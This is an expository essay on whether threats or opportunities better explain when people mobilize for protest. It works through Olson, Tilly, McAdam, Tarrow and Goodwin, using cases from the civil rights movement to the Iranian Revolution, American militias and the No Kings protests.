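# Threat and Opportunity as Triggers of Mass Mobilization

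## What counts as threat, opportunity and mobilization

Scholars of social movements most often explain the timing of protests, strikes and revolts by two kinds of change, threat and opportunity. An opportunity is a change that makes collective action more likely to win new gains. A threat is a loss that a group expects to suffer if it does not act. Sociologists and political scientists have disagreed for decades about which mobilizes more people, and the disagreement bears on how the public might respond to new dangers, including those from artificial intelligence.

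A hypothetical farming town shows how the terms differ. For a generation, the water ministry has overcharged the townspeople. This is a grievance, a condition they resent, but they have only complained about it in private. Then the government decrees a new dam that will flood their fields in two years. The decree adds a threat, because the town will lose its fields unless somebody stops the dam. It is also what sociologists call a suddenly imposed grievance, because the harm comes all at once from a single event. A river that eroded a metre of field each year could take the same land, but gradually. If there were no dam and an election instead brought in a minister willing to lower the water charges, the town would have an opportunity, even though nothing had got worse.

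In either story, if the townspeople start to hold meetings, collect money and march on the capital, they have mobilized. Mobilization is the process by which people who share an interest come to act on it together. It goes faster where they already have an organizational base, such as an irrigation cooperative, a parish hall, or a few neighbours who once ran a strike. The marchers also face a repressive threat, which is the harm that authorities may do to people because they act, such as beating or arresting them.

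### Free riding

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a town with so much to lose will not necessarily act, even if every farmer is rational and wants the dam stopped.

If the campaign succeeds, all the fields stay dry, including those of people who did not take part. The saved valley is what Olson called a public good, one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member enjoys it. One farmer's time and money barely change the odds of success. Each farmer can therefore reason that if the others win, he keeps his fields whether or not he helped, and if they lose, he has at least spared himself the effort and expense. He does better by staying home. His neighbours reason the same way, and the dam is built. Free riding means leaving the work and expense of collective action to others while sharing in its result.

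Olson argued that a farmer who stays home will not lead the others to do the same, because in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution. He compared such a group to a market of many small firms. All of them want a high price, yet each keeps raising its output, since no single firm's extra goods move the price and no rival notices them. Olson did not expect loyalty to solve the problem either. Patriotism is among the strongest shared feelings in modern life, but no major state has managed to support itself on voluntary gifts, so states collect taxes.

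The argument weakens in small or unequal groups, where one member may gain enough to pay for the public good alone. In Olson's notation, let V be the good's value to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the group's gain that goes to that member. The member's net gain from paying alone is F × V − C, which is positive only when F is greater than C/V. A landowner who holds half the valley may well meet this condition and hire the lawyers at his own expense, while the smallholders free-ride. In a valley of a thousand equal plots, probably nobody meets it, and on Olson's account people will contribute only under compulsion or for a separate reward limited to contributors. The cooperative might, for instance, reserve cheap seed for families that send someone to the march.

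Olson applied the same reasoning to Marx. A worker who would gain from a revolution still has no selfish reason to risk his life starting one, so political apathy may come from calculation rather than ignorance of one's interests. Gordon Tullock (1971) built a theory of revolt on this point in *The paradox of revolution*. He argued that because better government is a public good and one more rebel hardly affects the outcome, a person decides whether to join based on the rewards and punishments he expects for himself. Mass uprisings should therefore be rare however cruel the ruler, and dictators should mostly fall to coups by insiders, as Apolte (2015) summarizes in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*.

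Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) question Olson's prediction that large groups will fail. They note that empirical research contradicts it, and they find that research plausible because a larger group has more resources and more potential contributors. For example, a town of ten thousand is more likely than a hamlet to contain the few dozen people who will do the work.

Whether or not that objection holds, Olson's logic applies to threats and opportunities alike. Lower water charges and a valley without a dam are both public goods for the town. If threats do mobilize people better than opportunities, there must be another reason, such as how people value a loss or how few ways they have to escape it.

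### The cost of not acting and the cost of acting

In *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, the sociologist Paul Almeida (2019) distinguishes "grievance" from "threat", terms that scholars have often used as synonyms. He adopts a definition of grievances as "troublesome matters or conditions, and the feelings associated with them". Grievances may be decades old or quite new, but they matter for protest only once a group shares them. Most go long periods without leading to action, and Almeida argues that people are more likely to act on them when their political surroundings change. An opportunity gives people a chance to redress an old grievance, while a threat sharpens an existing grievance or creates a new one. People must also perceive the change. They will not protest a decree they have not heard of, or a flood they consider an act of God.

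Threat and opportunity can change independently. *The mobilizing effect of threat and opportunity* (2015), a master's thesis on the Occupy protests, reports that scholars once regarded threat as an obstacle to movements but no longer treat it as the inverse of opportunity. If the friendly minister loses office, the dam town's chances shrink, but no more of its fields are flooded. A decree and a friendly minister can also arrive in the same week, so threat and opportunity can increase together.

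A more troublesome confusion is between two kinds of threat: the harm people face if they don't act and the harm they risk by acting. The flood will hurt the farmer if he stays home, which gives him a reason to march. He can avoid arrest by staying home, so the risk of arrest is a reason not to march. Charles Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), an early and influential treatment, puts the two under separate headings, "Opportunity/Threat" and "Repression and Facilitation". *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* (Uysal, 2024) makes the same distinction for climate protest. It separates the "risk of inaction", which is the climate crisis, from the "risk of action", which is what activists in Germany may suffer politically for their activism.

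Much other work does not separate the cost of acting from the cost of not acting. Almeida lists four broad kinds of threat that drive movements: economic problems, damage to health or the environment, the erosion of rights, and state repression. State repression, as he uses the term, covers both costs. His example of repression that spurred protest is police abuse of African Americans, against which activists launched Black Lives Matter. That abuse affected people who had never been near a demonstration, so for them it was a cost of not acting. When he writes that repression at other times quells protest, he means the risks people run by joining. Both observations can be true because they concern different costs. Almeida also describes a "threat of legal repression" behind the huge American immigrant marches of 2006, some of which reportedly drew up to a million people. That threat was a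 bill that would have treated undocumented immigrants more harshly as criminals whether or not they marched, so it was also a cost of not acting.

This confusion affects how researchers judge the rival theories. Standard lists of political opportunities include a decline in repression, so a rise in repression can be called either a closing opportunity or a growing threat. If protest follows, a researcher can report either that the opportunity view failed or that the threat view succeeded, without having learned which harm people were responding to.

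Distinguishing the harm people risk by protesting from the harm they risk by staying home resolves many of these contradictions, but not all. In Libya and Syria in 2011, the authorities attacked people because they were protesting, and the movements took up arms. Violence against marchers can become a grievance, and where soldiers shoot bystanders as readily as marchers, staying home is no longer much safer than marching.

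### Measuring mobilization

Most researchers measure mobilization by counting protest events. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED), a widely used source, defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration of three or more people who do not themselves use violence. *Health worker protests and the COVID-19 pandemic* adopts this definition. Because the threshold is so low, small gatherings make up much of the total. ACLED recorded more than 400 Black Lives Matter protests a day in the United States at the peak in June 2020. *Do political protests mobilize voters?* counted only those that had at least 100 participants or turned violent, which reduced the peak to about 200 a day. The National Study of Protest Events (NSPE) put the average American protest at 61 people.

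What counts as one event also depends partly on convention. ACLED counts coordinated protests in different places as separate events. The main historical dataset for the United States, compiled from the *New York Times* for 1960 to 1995, records vigils and processions held in 21 cities on one day as a single event.

Newspapers also miss many protests. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues 2004) found that newspapers get the basic facts mostly right when they report a protest, but favour events that are large, violent or close by. Studies found that newspapers covered about half of all events in a few Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, but a much smaller share in Washington and Minsk. Myers and Caniglia (2004) showed that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together covered fewer than half of the American riots of the late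 1960s. Earl and colleagues concluded that researchers can use such data with care, since even a 5 percent sample would be enough if it were representative. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005) read the same literature and saw "very serious flaws" that the usual corrections might make worse.

Michael Biggs's more basic objection, in *Size Matters* (2015), is that a count of events gives ten people with placards the same weight as a million. In police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991, 1 percent of the events accounted for 69 percent of the demonstrators. Such differences don't average out over a year. Across the American data for 1960 to 1995, the yearly number of demonstrations and the yearly number of demonstrators had a correlation of only 0.10, and while the number of events peaked in the mid-1960s, participation peaked in 1982. Of 41 articles that Biggs collected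 from leading sociology journals, 83 percent measured protest by the number of events, and only four used total participation. Many findings about what "increases protest" are therefore about the number of separate gatherings, which is a poor guide to mass mobilization.

Turnout is the better measure for that purpose, but estimates of it can differ widely. The organizers of the Million Man March in 1995 claimed a million participants, while the US Park Police calculated 400,000. Congress then forbade federal police forces to estimate crowds. Biggs thinks the problem is manageable if researchers care about orders of magnitude, since the march was among the largest in American history by either figure. Turnout also leaves out how long people took part and what they risked, so someone who marches for an afternoon counts as much as someone who strikes for a month.

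Donations show that people will give up something of value for a cause, and experimenters can measure them exactly by giving participants a small sum to keep or donate. But donating is usually private and safe, so it is weak evidence of who would confront police at a protest. Using donations to measure mobilization also favours groups that have money over groups that have time.

Surveys can reach the people who stayed home, whom counts of marchers omit and whose reasons matter just as much to the dispute. But respondents misreport. In a survey that Barrie and Frey (2021) discuss in *Faces in the crowd*, 18.6 percent of Ukrainians said they had taken part in the Orange Revolution of 2004. That would be 7.4 million people, one of the largest mobilizations in world history, and Barrie and Frey suspect that many claimed to have taken part because the revolution had succeeded. The choice of questions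 can also mislead. *Has Protest Increased Since the 1970s?* (2015), another paper by Biggs, traces a supposed worldwide rise in protest to a questionnaire from early-1970s Britain that asked about unofficial strikes but not about strikes in general.

Interviewing people at the protest itself avoids some false claims of attendance, but it leaves out everyone who did not come. Researchers also need to know about the protest in advance. The most ambitious project of this kind covered 92 demonstrations in seven European countries, and its staff contacted organizers and police at least two weeks before each one. Such data will seldom include a crowd that gathers the morning after a decree, which makes it harder to compare sudden threats with slow-moving opportunities.

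### The dispute

Few scholars hold that only threats or only opportunities can mobilize people. They disagree about which matters more, and under what conditions. Almeida recounts that scholars of the politics around movements wrote mostly about opportunities in the 1980s and 1990s, and that interest in threat revived from the late 1990s. Tilly had argued in 1978 that a threat tends to produce more collective action than an opportunity of the same size. Later writers found support for that idea in loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A farmer, for example, might fight harder to keep a field than to acquire a similar one. The counterargument is that frightened people with no prospect of winning tend not to act. Which trigger matters more may well depend on how dangerous it is to act, how suddenly the harm arrives, and how organized the group already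 is.

Threat and opportunity usually occur together in real cases. In a comparison of 11 oil and gas pipeline projects across 16 developing countries, which Almeida cites, conflict most often arose where communities faced both a threat, such as environmental damage, and an opportunity, such as a public consultation. Goldstone and Tilly (2001), in *Threat (and Opportunity)*, describe South Africa in the 1980s, where black trade unions had become legal, colour bars on jobs were disappearing and foreign support was growing. In the same years, local councils raised rents and evicted people who could not pay, and in 1985 the government declared a state of emergency and then detained thousands of activists without trial. About 575 organizations joined together in the United Democratic Front, and black mobilization accelerated. Researchers who emphasize threat and those who emphasize opportunity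 can both cite this case as evidence. To tell the two triggers apart, researchers need settings in which one changes while the other stays constant, or in which similar people face a gain and a loss of about the same size.

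## The view that people mobilize when opportunities open

*Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) counts African-American protests reported in the *New York Times*. There were fewer than four a year from 1948 to 1954, 240 in 1965, and about seven a year from 1976 to 1997. Racial discrimination did not rise and fall this sharply, so changes in its severity alone cannot explain the changes in protest.

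Scholars who emphasize opportunity argue that grievances are common and hardly change, so grievances cannot explain why protest is rare and comes in waves. In their view, protest depends on the chance of success, which changes more. People who have wanted something for years act when a new ally, a quarrel among their rulers or a more tolerant police force gives them reason to think they can get it.

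The political scientist Sidney Tarrow, in *Power in Movement*, supports the argument with the strikes of the 1930s. Workers normally strike more in booms, when employers need them, and less in slumps. But during the Great Depression, when unemployment threatened workers across the West, French and American workers struck and occupied factories on an unprecedented scale, while British workers stayed fairly quiet and the Nazis brutally repressed German labour. Tarrow attributes the difference to the Popular Front government in France and Roosevelt's New Deal administration in the United States, which were both willing to change labour relations and reluctant to suppress strikers. Four countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways too, but hardship alone cannot explain why workers struck in two of them and not in the others.

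### From Tocqueville to Tarrow

Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in his 1850s study of the French Revolution that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. People put up with an abuse while it seems inevitable and find it intolerable once they can imagine escaping it. Tarrow sees the same pattern in the last years of the Soviet Union. Gorbachev's reforms gave liberal groups room to organize, their example encouraged others, including separatists in the outlying republics, and the leadership gradually lost the will to resist.

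*Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004) describes how social scientists came to this view. In the 1950s, they wrote about movements with Nazism in mind and regarded the people who joined as irrational and isolated. Studies of 1960s activists contradicted this. Members of the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, for instance, tended to belong to many other organizations. Researchers then asked how organizers overcome free riding, but they mostly treated the political surroundings as fixed, which opportunity theorists set out to correct.

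Peter Eisinger (1973) was the first to use the term "political opportunity" explicitly, in a study of why some American cities had more unrest than others in the 1960s. He found the most protest in cities whose governments were partly open to citizens' demands. People feared repression under closed governments and had easier ways to get what they wanted under fully open ones. Protest therefore rises as a closed system begins to open and falls as it opens further. Tilly used the same curve to explain change over time. In Britain, as Parliament became more democratic, popular politics moved from the streets into parties and elections.

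Later researchers concentrated on the rising half of the curve. Doug McAdam (1982) studied Black Americans, who had been shut out of politics, and Tarrow studied Italy from 1965 to 1975, where one group's protests encouraged the next until workers, students and religious reformers were all protesting. In both accounts, opportunities expanded before people mobilized. By 1994 Tarrow was arguing that even people with mild grievances and few resources may form a movement if opportunities open, while people with deep grievances and ample resources may not if opportunities stay closed.

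### What counts as an opening

McAdam and Tarrow give slightly different lists, which together contain five kinds of change.

One kind of opportunity is greater access to political institutions. If officials begin to hold hearings or let a group vote, its members have some chance of a response and are more likely to press for their other demands. Another is a shift in electoral alignments, which can help even people who have gained no new rights. When voters move between parties and majorities become uncertain, a bloc that politicians used to ignore may decide the next election, so they start to compete for it.

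Divisions within the elite create opportunities partly because the losing faction, out of ambition, looks for outside support and may take up a popular cause to get it. Opposition movements in Spain and Brazil used splits between hard-liners and soft-liners in the 1970s and 1980s. Influential allies can protect a movement or negotiate for people whom officials would not otherwise meet. American farmworkers in the 1960s had outside supporters that their predecessors in the 1940s had lacked, and they did much better.

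These four changes mainly make mobilization more likely to succeed, while a decline in repression mainly makes it less risky. McAdam counts such a decline as a dimension of opportunity, but Tarrow, in his 2011 edition, puts the state's capacity and will to control dissent under "threat".

People can underestimate or overestimate political opportunities. Before 1989, eastern Europeans did not know how weak their governments were and were too afraid to protest. In Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign, Chinese critics spoke out because the regime seemed to be opening up, and the authorities then identified and punished them.

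### The American civil rights movement

The best-known application of the theory is *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970* (McAdam 1999, first published in 1982). Its explanation begins decades before the famous protests, when the southern cotton economy collapsed, Black families moved to northern cities, and lynchings became less frequent. As Meyer summarizes the argument, these changes made organizing easier and less dangerous. They also made Black voters more valuable politically, because large numbers of them could vote in the North. Meanwhile segregationist Democrats in the South were defecting to the Republicans, which gave the national Democratic Party more reason to seek Black support.

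The Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which declared school segregation unconstitutional, was another visible sign that the federal government might take the movement's side. McAdam calls the resulting change of outlook "cognitive liberation", meaning that people come to see their situation as unjust and open to change. Congress debated civil rights bills, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson endorsed the cause and gave activists some protection. Each success also persuaded more people that protest could work. McAdam thinks the movement also needed places to organize, and he gives a central role to Black churches, Black colleges and southern chapters of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). He explains the movement's decline in similar terms. Activists split over aims and tactics, urban riots reduced outside sympathy for them,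 and the authorities repressed some groups.

Jenkins and colleagues tested this account statistically by extending McAdam's yearly protest counts to cover 1948 to 1997 and comparing them with political, economic and organizational conditions. Other things being equal, years in which the parties divided control of the presidency and Congress had more than twice as many protests as years of single-party control. Protest also increased with the strength of northern Democrats in Congress when a Democrat was president. But each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 11 percent fewer protests. This fits the falling half of Eisinger's curve, since people with representatives in Congress have less need to protest.

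The study also found more frequent protest when racial income inequality was greater and when the NAACP had more members. It concludes that opportunities, grievances and organization all contribute, and does not show that opportunity outweighs the others. Some of the evidence for opportunity is weaker than it looks. The largest political effect, a more than elevenfold increase in protest, is for elections before 1968 in which a Republican incumbent was running. The reasoning is that Cold War competition for the support of newly independent countries had made segregation an embarrassment, so such presidents were likely to respond to protest. But only two elections qualify, 1956 and 1960 (counting Vice President Nixon as an incumbent). The Montgomery bus boycott and the lunch-counter sit-ins took place in those years, and may have happened then for other reasons. The country also had a divided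 government or a Democratic president, both of which count as openings, in every year of the study except 1953 and 1954.

Protesters can also create the openings that later seem to explain their protests. In 1941 A. Philip Randolph planned a march on Washington, and President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the defence industries before anyone had marched. A researcher who saw only the ban might take it for a spontaneous concession by the elite.

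### Iran: an opening that people perceived

The Iranian Revolution of 1979 is harder for the theory to explain. In 1978 the shah still had American backing and an intact military, according to a profile of the sociologist Charles Kurzman in Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. In a 1996 article, Kurzman argued that Iranians saw an opportunity in the opposition's growing strength, though the structure of the state did not reflect one.

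A common explanation is that President Carter's human-rights policy pushed the shah to liberalize, which made the first protests possible. Kurzman rejects this. *The improbable revolt*, a Times Higher Education review of his book on the Iranian revolution, notes his point that Carter's 1977 visit seemed to exempt the shah from the policy, and that the shah then clamped down on the opposition.

Kurzman's *The Qum Protests and the Coming of the Iranian Revolution* (2003) compares two protests by seminary students in the Iranian city of Qum, one in June 1975 and the other in January 1978. Security forces suppressed both. The first caused almost no public outcry, while the second quickly became a rallying point for the revolution. Kurzman reports little difference between the two dates in the economy or in political opportunity. However, the opposition had mobilized during 1977, and the Islamists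 in particular had become optimistic. Because organization and confidence improved together, the comparison cannot show how much each mattered.

Once the protests had begun in Iran, people watched one another. *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (Kurzman 2004) quotes a cement worker who spoke up only when he was certain that others were against the shah. Kurzman finds that bigger crowds encouraged Iranians to join because they offered safety and a chance to take part in history. Olson's logic instead predicts that a movement that seems likely to win will attract more free riders. In surveys of a Dutch union movement, West German opponents of nuclear power and the East German protesters of 1989, respondents who expected a larger turnout were also more likely to take part. Free riding may still have been common, as few people admit to it.

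Hardly anyone in Iran expected the monarchy to fall. Less than four months before it did, Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran of the liberal opposition, was urging Ayatollah Khomeini to accept the shah's offer of parliamentary elections. Iranians did come to see success as more likely, so the case supports the claim that people act when they think they can win. But it counts against the stronger claim that researchers can trace that belief to the prior condition of the state.

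Parsa describes the regime differently from Kurzman. In *Social Origins of the Iranian Revolution*, he argues that the structure of the Iranian state did make it vulnerable, and that reforms gave workers, intellectuals and clergy an opportunity to mobilize.

### A test on fifty cases

Jeff Goodwin and James Jasper, two prominent critics of the theory, edited the 2012 volume *Contention in Context*, which examines how often the supposed openings appear when people mobilize. Goodwin's concluding chapter, *Are Protestors Opportunists?*, covers fifty cases, from French peasant revolts in 1789 to the Taliban in the 1990s. For each, an analyst read at least one published study and judged whether any of four factors was clearly important.

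| Factor | Cases in which it mattered, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Divisions within the elite | 24 |
| Elite allies | 24 |
| Increasing access to the political system | 8 |
| Declining repression | 7 |
| At least one of the four | 31 |
| None of the four | 19 |

The 19 cases in which no opportunity opened include Iran, the Chinese student movement of 1989 and the American movement against the Vietnam War in 1964 and 1965. The evidence on repression fits the theory worst. The analysts noted intense or increasing repression in nine cases and thought a decline in repression had mattered in seven.

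Openings appeared far more often under undemocratic governments. At least one factor mattered in 21 of the 26 cases in wholly or mainly undemocratic settings, compared with 10 of the 24 in democratic ones. Four of the democratic cases were purely cultural movements, such as hip-hop and Alcoholics Anonymous, which wanted little from the state. Excluding them raises the democratic share only to half. The difference may be because people who can protest safely have less need to wait for an opening.

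The table is good evidence that people can mobilize without any of the four openings. It cannot show whether openings make mobilization more likely, because people mobilized in all fifty cases. To find out, researchers would also need cases in which an opening appeared and nobody mobilized.

The coding is also open to dispute. Goodwin had earlier directed a similar review of one hundred books, which found at least one of the factors in 59. Meyer notes that its coders often disagreed, and that some of the books' authors had never looked for opportunities because they wrote before the theory existed. In the later table, Kurzman himself was the analyst who found no opening in Iran, and one of his two sources was a book by Parsa, who thinks there was one.

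### Whether the concept can be wrong

Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, argue that the theory is "tautological, trivial, inadequate, or just plain wrong", depending on how its terms are defined. If an opportunity is anything that helps people act together, every movement has had one by definition, but if the term covers only a few specific changes, many movements arose without one. They find that researchers usually deal with this problem by counting more kinds of change as opportunities. One study of the American movement against intervention in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the activists were protesting his policies there.

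Researchers can disagree about whether opportunities were opening or closing in the same case. McAdam, a leading proponent of the theory, conceded that the gay liberation movement seemed to arise while opportunities were contracting, since Richard Nixon had just replaced a Democratic president. In Goodwin's table, however, the analyst credited the movement with all four openings.

Formal tests have not settled the matter. Meyer, who defends the approach, lists 11 studies that compared it with other explanations. Five favoured it, four did not, and two were mixed. But in two of the five favourable studies, people mobilized in response to a threat, which the researchers had classified as a form of opportunity. Another two concerned a movement's influence on policy and a reduction in riots. The fifth found that the Townsend movement, a 1930s campaign for old-age pensions, gained more members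 in states with sympathetic politicians and a favourable party system. Goodwin's table draws on that same study and records none of the four openings. Ramos (2008) concludes in *Opportunity for Whom?* that existing research makes it hard to tell whether people mobilize when opportunities open or when they close.

Meyer accepts much of this criticism but thinks researchers can answer it by specifying who has the opportunity and what it is an opportunity to do. An excluded minority may need an opening before it can protest. Middle-class environmental and peace groups can usually lobby instead, and they protest when officials stop listening. American campaigners against nuclear weapons won their widest support when government policy was most hawkish and they had the least access to policymakers. Visible activism was least likely when advocates of arms control held office. Conditions that favor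 mobilization can therefore be unfavorable for changing policy.

This version is easier to test, because a researcher can establish how much access a group has before seeing whether it protests. But it also explains much less. If established groups mobilize because a government adopts a policy they fear and stops listening to them, they are responding to a threat, and calling that threat an opportunity hides the disagreement between the two explanations.

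## The view that people mobilize when losses loom

In 1978, Tilly treated threat as a distinct factor alongside opportunity, before McAdam and Tarrow made opportunity the central concept in the field. Writers who emphasize threat still begin with his model. It puts gains and losses on one scale, so researchers can ask whether a loss mobilizes a group more than an equal gain.

### Tilly's model

The scale measures how much an expected change would help or harm a group's interests. It runs from −1, the complete destruction of those interests, through 0, no change, to +1, their complete realization. Each change also has a probability, which is the chance that a threatened harm will come if the group does nothing, or that an opportunity will bring its gain if the group acts. Tilly multiplies the size of the change by its probability and ignores the sign. In the simplest version of the model,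 the larger this product, the more collective action the group takes.

Suppose the farming town would lose 0.4 on this scale if the dam were built, and the government has a 0.5 chance of building it unless the farmers act. Multiplying the loss by the probability gives 0.2. In another year, the farmers have a 0.5 chance of gaining 0.4 by campaigning for lower water charges, which also gives 0.2. The simple model implies equal amounts of collective action in the two years. Tilly thought this implausible and drew a second diagram, in which action increases faster with threat than with opportunity. He would therefore expect more meetings and marches against the dam than for lower charges, though he did not estimate how many more.

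A group can do only as much as its people, money and organization allow. In the second diagram, a threatened group reaches that limit well before the threat is large enough to destroy it. A town already doing all it can against the dam would not march more if the government doubled the size of the reservoir.

Tilly gave three reasons for the asymmetry. First, a group can often respond to a threat with routines it already has, while pursuing an opportunity tends to require new organization. European peasants could use their village networks to gather and chase away a tax collector, but found it much harder to send a delegation to the capital to demand lower taxes. Second, people inflate the value of what they have when somebody tries to take it, so villagers would do more to keep a common pasture than to acquire another of the same size. Third, people generalize more readily from threats than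 from opportunities. The dam decree may convince the farmers that the government will take their grazing land next, but a cut in water charges is unlikely to convince them that it will also build them a school.

He called these hypotheses rather than established facts, and his example of the peasants shows why. Chasing off a tax collector and petitioning the capital differ in distance and difficulty, as well as in whether people are defending something or asking for more. Peasants would have found it just as hard to travel to the capital to stop a new tax. The argument about routines is therefore partly about familiar tactics, and it implies that people would mobilize more readily for a nearby opportunity than against a distant threat.

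The argument about pastures is easier to isolate, and psychologists have run many experiments on losses and gains. But it depends on what counts as the "same" size of loss and gain (the quotation marks are Tilly's). If size means acres, villagers who fight harder to keep a pasture than to gain an equally large one are showing an asymmetry. The asymmetry disappears if size means how much they value each pasture, because they are then only responding to a larger stake.

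Tilly thought the asymmetry made every political system deeply conservative. Groups with an established place in politics fight harder to avoid losing power than to gain more of it, and they resist newcomers whose interests conflict with their own. He borrowed an example from Max Heirich's study of the University of California at Berkeley in 1965, where officials tolerated an obscene entry in a fraternity contest but not the obscene signs of the Free Speech Movement. A faculty member told Heirich that the fraternity members were letting off steam and would go back to respectable life, while the activists wanted to tear society down. On this view, an opportunity for one group is often a threat to another, so when a movement begins to win, its opponents are likely to mobilize too.

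Tilly's model does not account for whether acting would prevent a threatened loss. He defines the probability of a gain as the chance of the gain if the group acts, so it depends on how well acting would work. But he defines the probability of a loss as the chance of the loss if the group stays passive. An inevitable flood would therefore have a probability of 1 and count as a large threat, even though no protest could prevent it.

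### Weighing the cost of inaction against repression

In their 2001 chapter, Goldstone and Tilly separate opportunity, the probability that protest will bring about what a group wants, from threat. Threat covers both the harm the group expects if it does nothing and the harm it expects from protesting, such as repression. In their account, people weigh all of these together. A group may accept severe repression if it expects to win or if doing nothing would be ruinous, and the same group may avoid even a small risk if it sees little chance of success.

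A simplified inequality, which is not in Goldstone and Tilly's own notation, illustrates this. Let L be the loss the town would suffer from the dam, d the amount by which protest would reduce the probability of that loss, and R the expected harm from repression. Protest is worthwhile for the town as a whole when d × L is greater than R. If the valley is worth 100 and protest would lower the chance of the dam from 0.9 to 0.6, then d is 0.3 and protest reduces the expected loss by 30. The farmers should march if the harm they expect from beatings and arrests is 20, but not if the government sends soldiers and the expected harm rises to 50. If the government then decides to flood their houses as well, raising L to 200, protest reduces the expected loss by 60 and they should march despite the soldiers.

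If protest has no effect on the dam, d is 0 and even an enormous loss gives the farmers no reason to march, except perhaps anger or principle. So threat and opportunity are not really alternatives under Goldstone and Tilly's definitions, because threatened people also need some chance of success. The remaining question between the two views is how small a chance is enough when the loss is large. The calculation applies only to the group, since one farmer's presence hardly changes d and he can still free-ride.

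In Goldstone and Tilly's South African case, all three terms of the calculation moved in favour of protest. Rent rises, evictions and the demolition of illegally built shacks made staying passive more harmful, while legal unions and foreign support probably improved the chances of success. The government's failed attempt to win over Indian and mixed-race citizens with separate, subordinate parliaments made blanket repression harder to manage.

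### Disrupted routines

Opportunity theorists had argued that grievances hardly change and so cannot explain when people protest. The sociologist David Snow and three colleagues replied in the journal Mobilization (1998) by pointing to a kind of grievance that does change. They argued that people become more likely to act together when something disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, the "quotidian", the everyday practices and expectations they take for granted. Decades of poverty may be part of people's routine, but the sudden loss of a job, a home or a water supply forces them to notice, and to work out again, what they used to do without thinking.

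The argument revived part of the older view that social breakdown causes unrest. That view had lost support once researchers found that activists were well connected. Snow and colleagues avoided this problem by arguing that routines can break down while relationships survive. When a village's wells run dry, for example, people can't carry on their daily routines, but neighbours still know and trust one another.

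Besides accidents, the disruptions they described include intrusions into places people consider private or safe, changes in people's ability to make a living, and abrupt changes in how authorities exercise control, for example in a prison. Almeida notes that they also drew on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky decisions, to argue that people facing a loss are more motivated to act than people who might gain. According to the theory, people also take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, which might explain why some of them face the police.

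This account also predicts that the people who mobilize will be those whose lives have changed most, who are not necessarily the worst off. It fits the long quiet periods that opportunity theorists emphasized. However, disruption can also take away the time, money and stable home that people need to organize, so its size alone is unlikely to predict how much protest follows.

### Four kinds of threat

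Almeida's four kinds of threat cover movements with very different aims. His examples of economic problems include Argentina, where job losses around the turn of the century were similar to those in the United States in the 1930s, and unemployed workers built one of the largest movements in Latin America. For damage to health or the environment, he cites the climate march in New York in September 2014, which drew up to 400,000 people and coincided with more than 2,000 events elsewhere. For the erosion of rights, he cites Honduras, where the military removed the elected president, Manuel Zelaya, in 2009 and protests continued until he returned in 2011. Some of these protests reportedly reached 400,000 people.

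Unlike most other threats, state repression can change the form of protest as well as the amount. Almeida contrasts the armed uprisings in Libya and Syria with Jordan, where the government used milder methods and the conflict did not escalate in the same way. Repeated electoral fraud can have a similar effect. El Salvador's military regime held four fraudulent national elections between 1972 and 1978. Huge numbers of centre-left opposition supporters at first demonstrated peacefully, and many later backed armed revolutionaries.

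These cases show that threats of each kind can precede very large movements. They do not show how often threats lead to movements, because Almeida collected cases in which people did mobilize. For instance, he cites a study that found 17 major mobilizations against electoral fraud in Eurasia, Africa and Latin America between 1991 and 2005. To judge how often fraud mobilizes people, one would also need the number of stolen elections that nobody contested.

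### American militias

If Tilly was right about how people react when their position declines, threat should also explain movements that resist social change. In the 1990s, armed right-wing militias and related "patriot" groups, which regarded the federal government as a danger to citizens' liberties, spread across the United States. Nella Van Dyke and Sarah Soule (2002) tested whether such groups were more numerous where economic and social change posed a greater threat to the people likely to join them. Almeida cites their study as evidence linking right-wing mobilization to unemployment and the loss of industry.

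An important strength of the design is that researchers can measure the threat without knowing where militias formed, because government statisticians record jobs for unrelated reasons. The comparison also includes places with few militias.

Freilich and Pridemore (2005) confirmed only part of this explanation. In *A reassessment of state-level covariates of militia groups*, they compared the number of militia groups in different states and tested rival explanations. States that had lost more farm jobs had more groups, as earlier research had found. So did states with more social disorganization. But the study found no association with general economic deprivation, or with the empowerment of women or minorities, which potential members might have seen as a threat to their status. It also did not find more groups in states with a hospitable political climate, the study's closest measure of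 opportunity.

The loss of a particular livelihood therefore has better support as a cause than economic hardship or declining status in general. Freilich and Pridemore warn that different measures of the same concept can lead to different conclusions, which may explain some of the disagreement. State totals also cannot show whether the people who lost farm jobs were the ones who joined, and counting groups, like counting protests, does not measure how large each one was.

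### The "No Kings" protests

The "No Kings" protests, nationwide demonstrations against Donald Trump's second administration, are a much larger recent case. A coalition of progressive groups held the first round on 14 June 2025. The organizers estimated that more than 5 million people took part, according to Fortune (2026). The Crowd Counting Consortium, which compiles data on American protests, estimated between 2 and 4.8 million at more than 2,150 events, according to Waging Nonviolence's *New data shows No Kings was one of the largest days* (2025). The consortium could not confirm figures for 18 percent of the events, almost all of them in small towns. It estimates that 3.2 to 5.3 million people joined the Women's March of January 2017, probably the largest single-day demonstration in the country until then.

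Organizers estimated that 7 million people took part in the second round, on 18 October 2025. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris estimated a median of 5 million and an upper bound of 6.5 million from crowdsourced counts (*Second "No Kings Day" protests the largest single-day political protest ever*, 2025). For the third round, on 28 March 2026, organizers estimated 8 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

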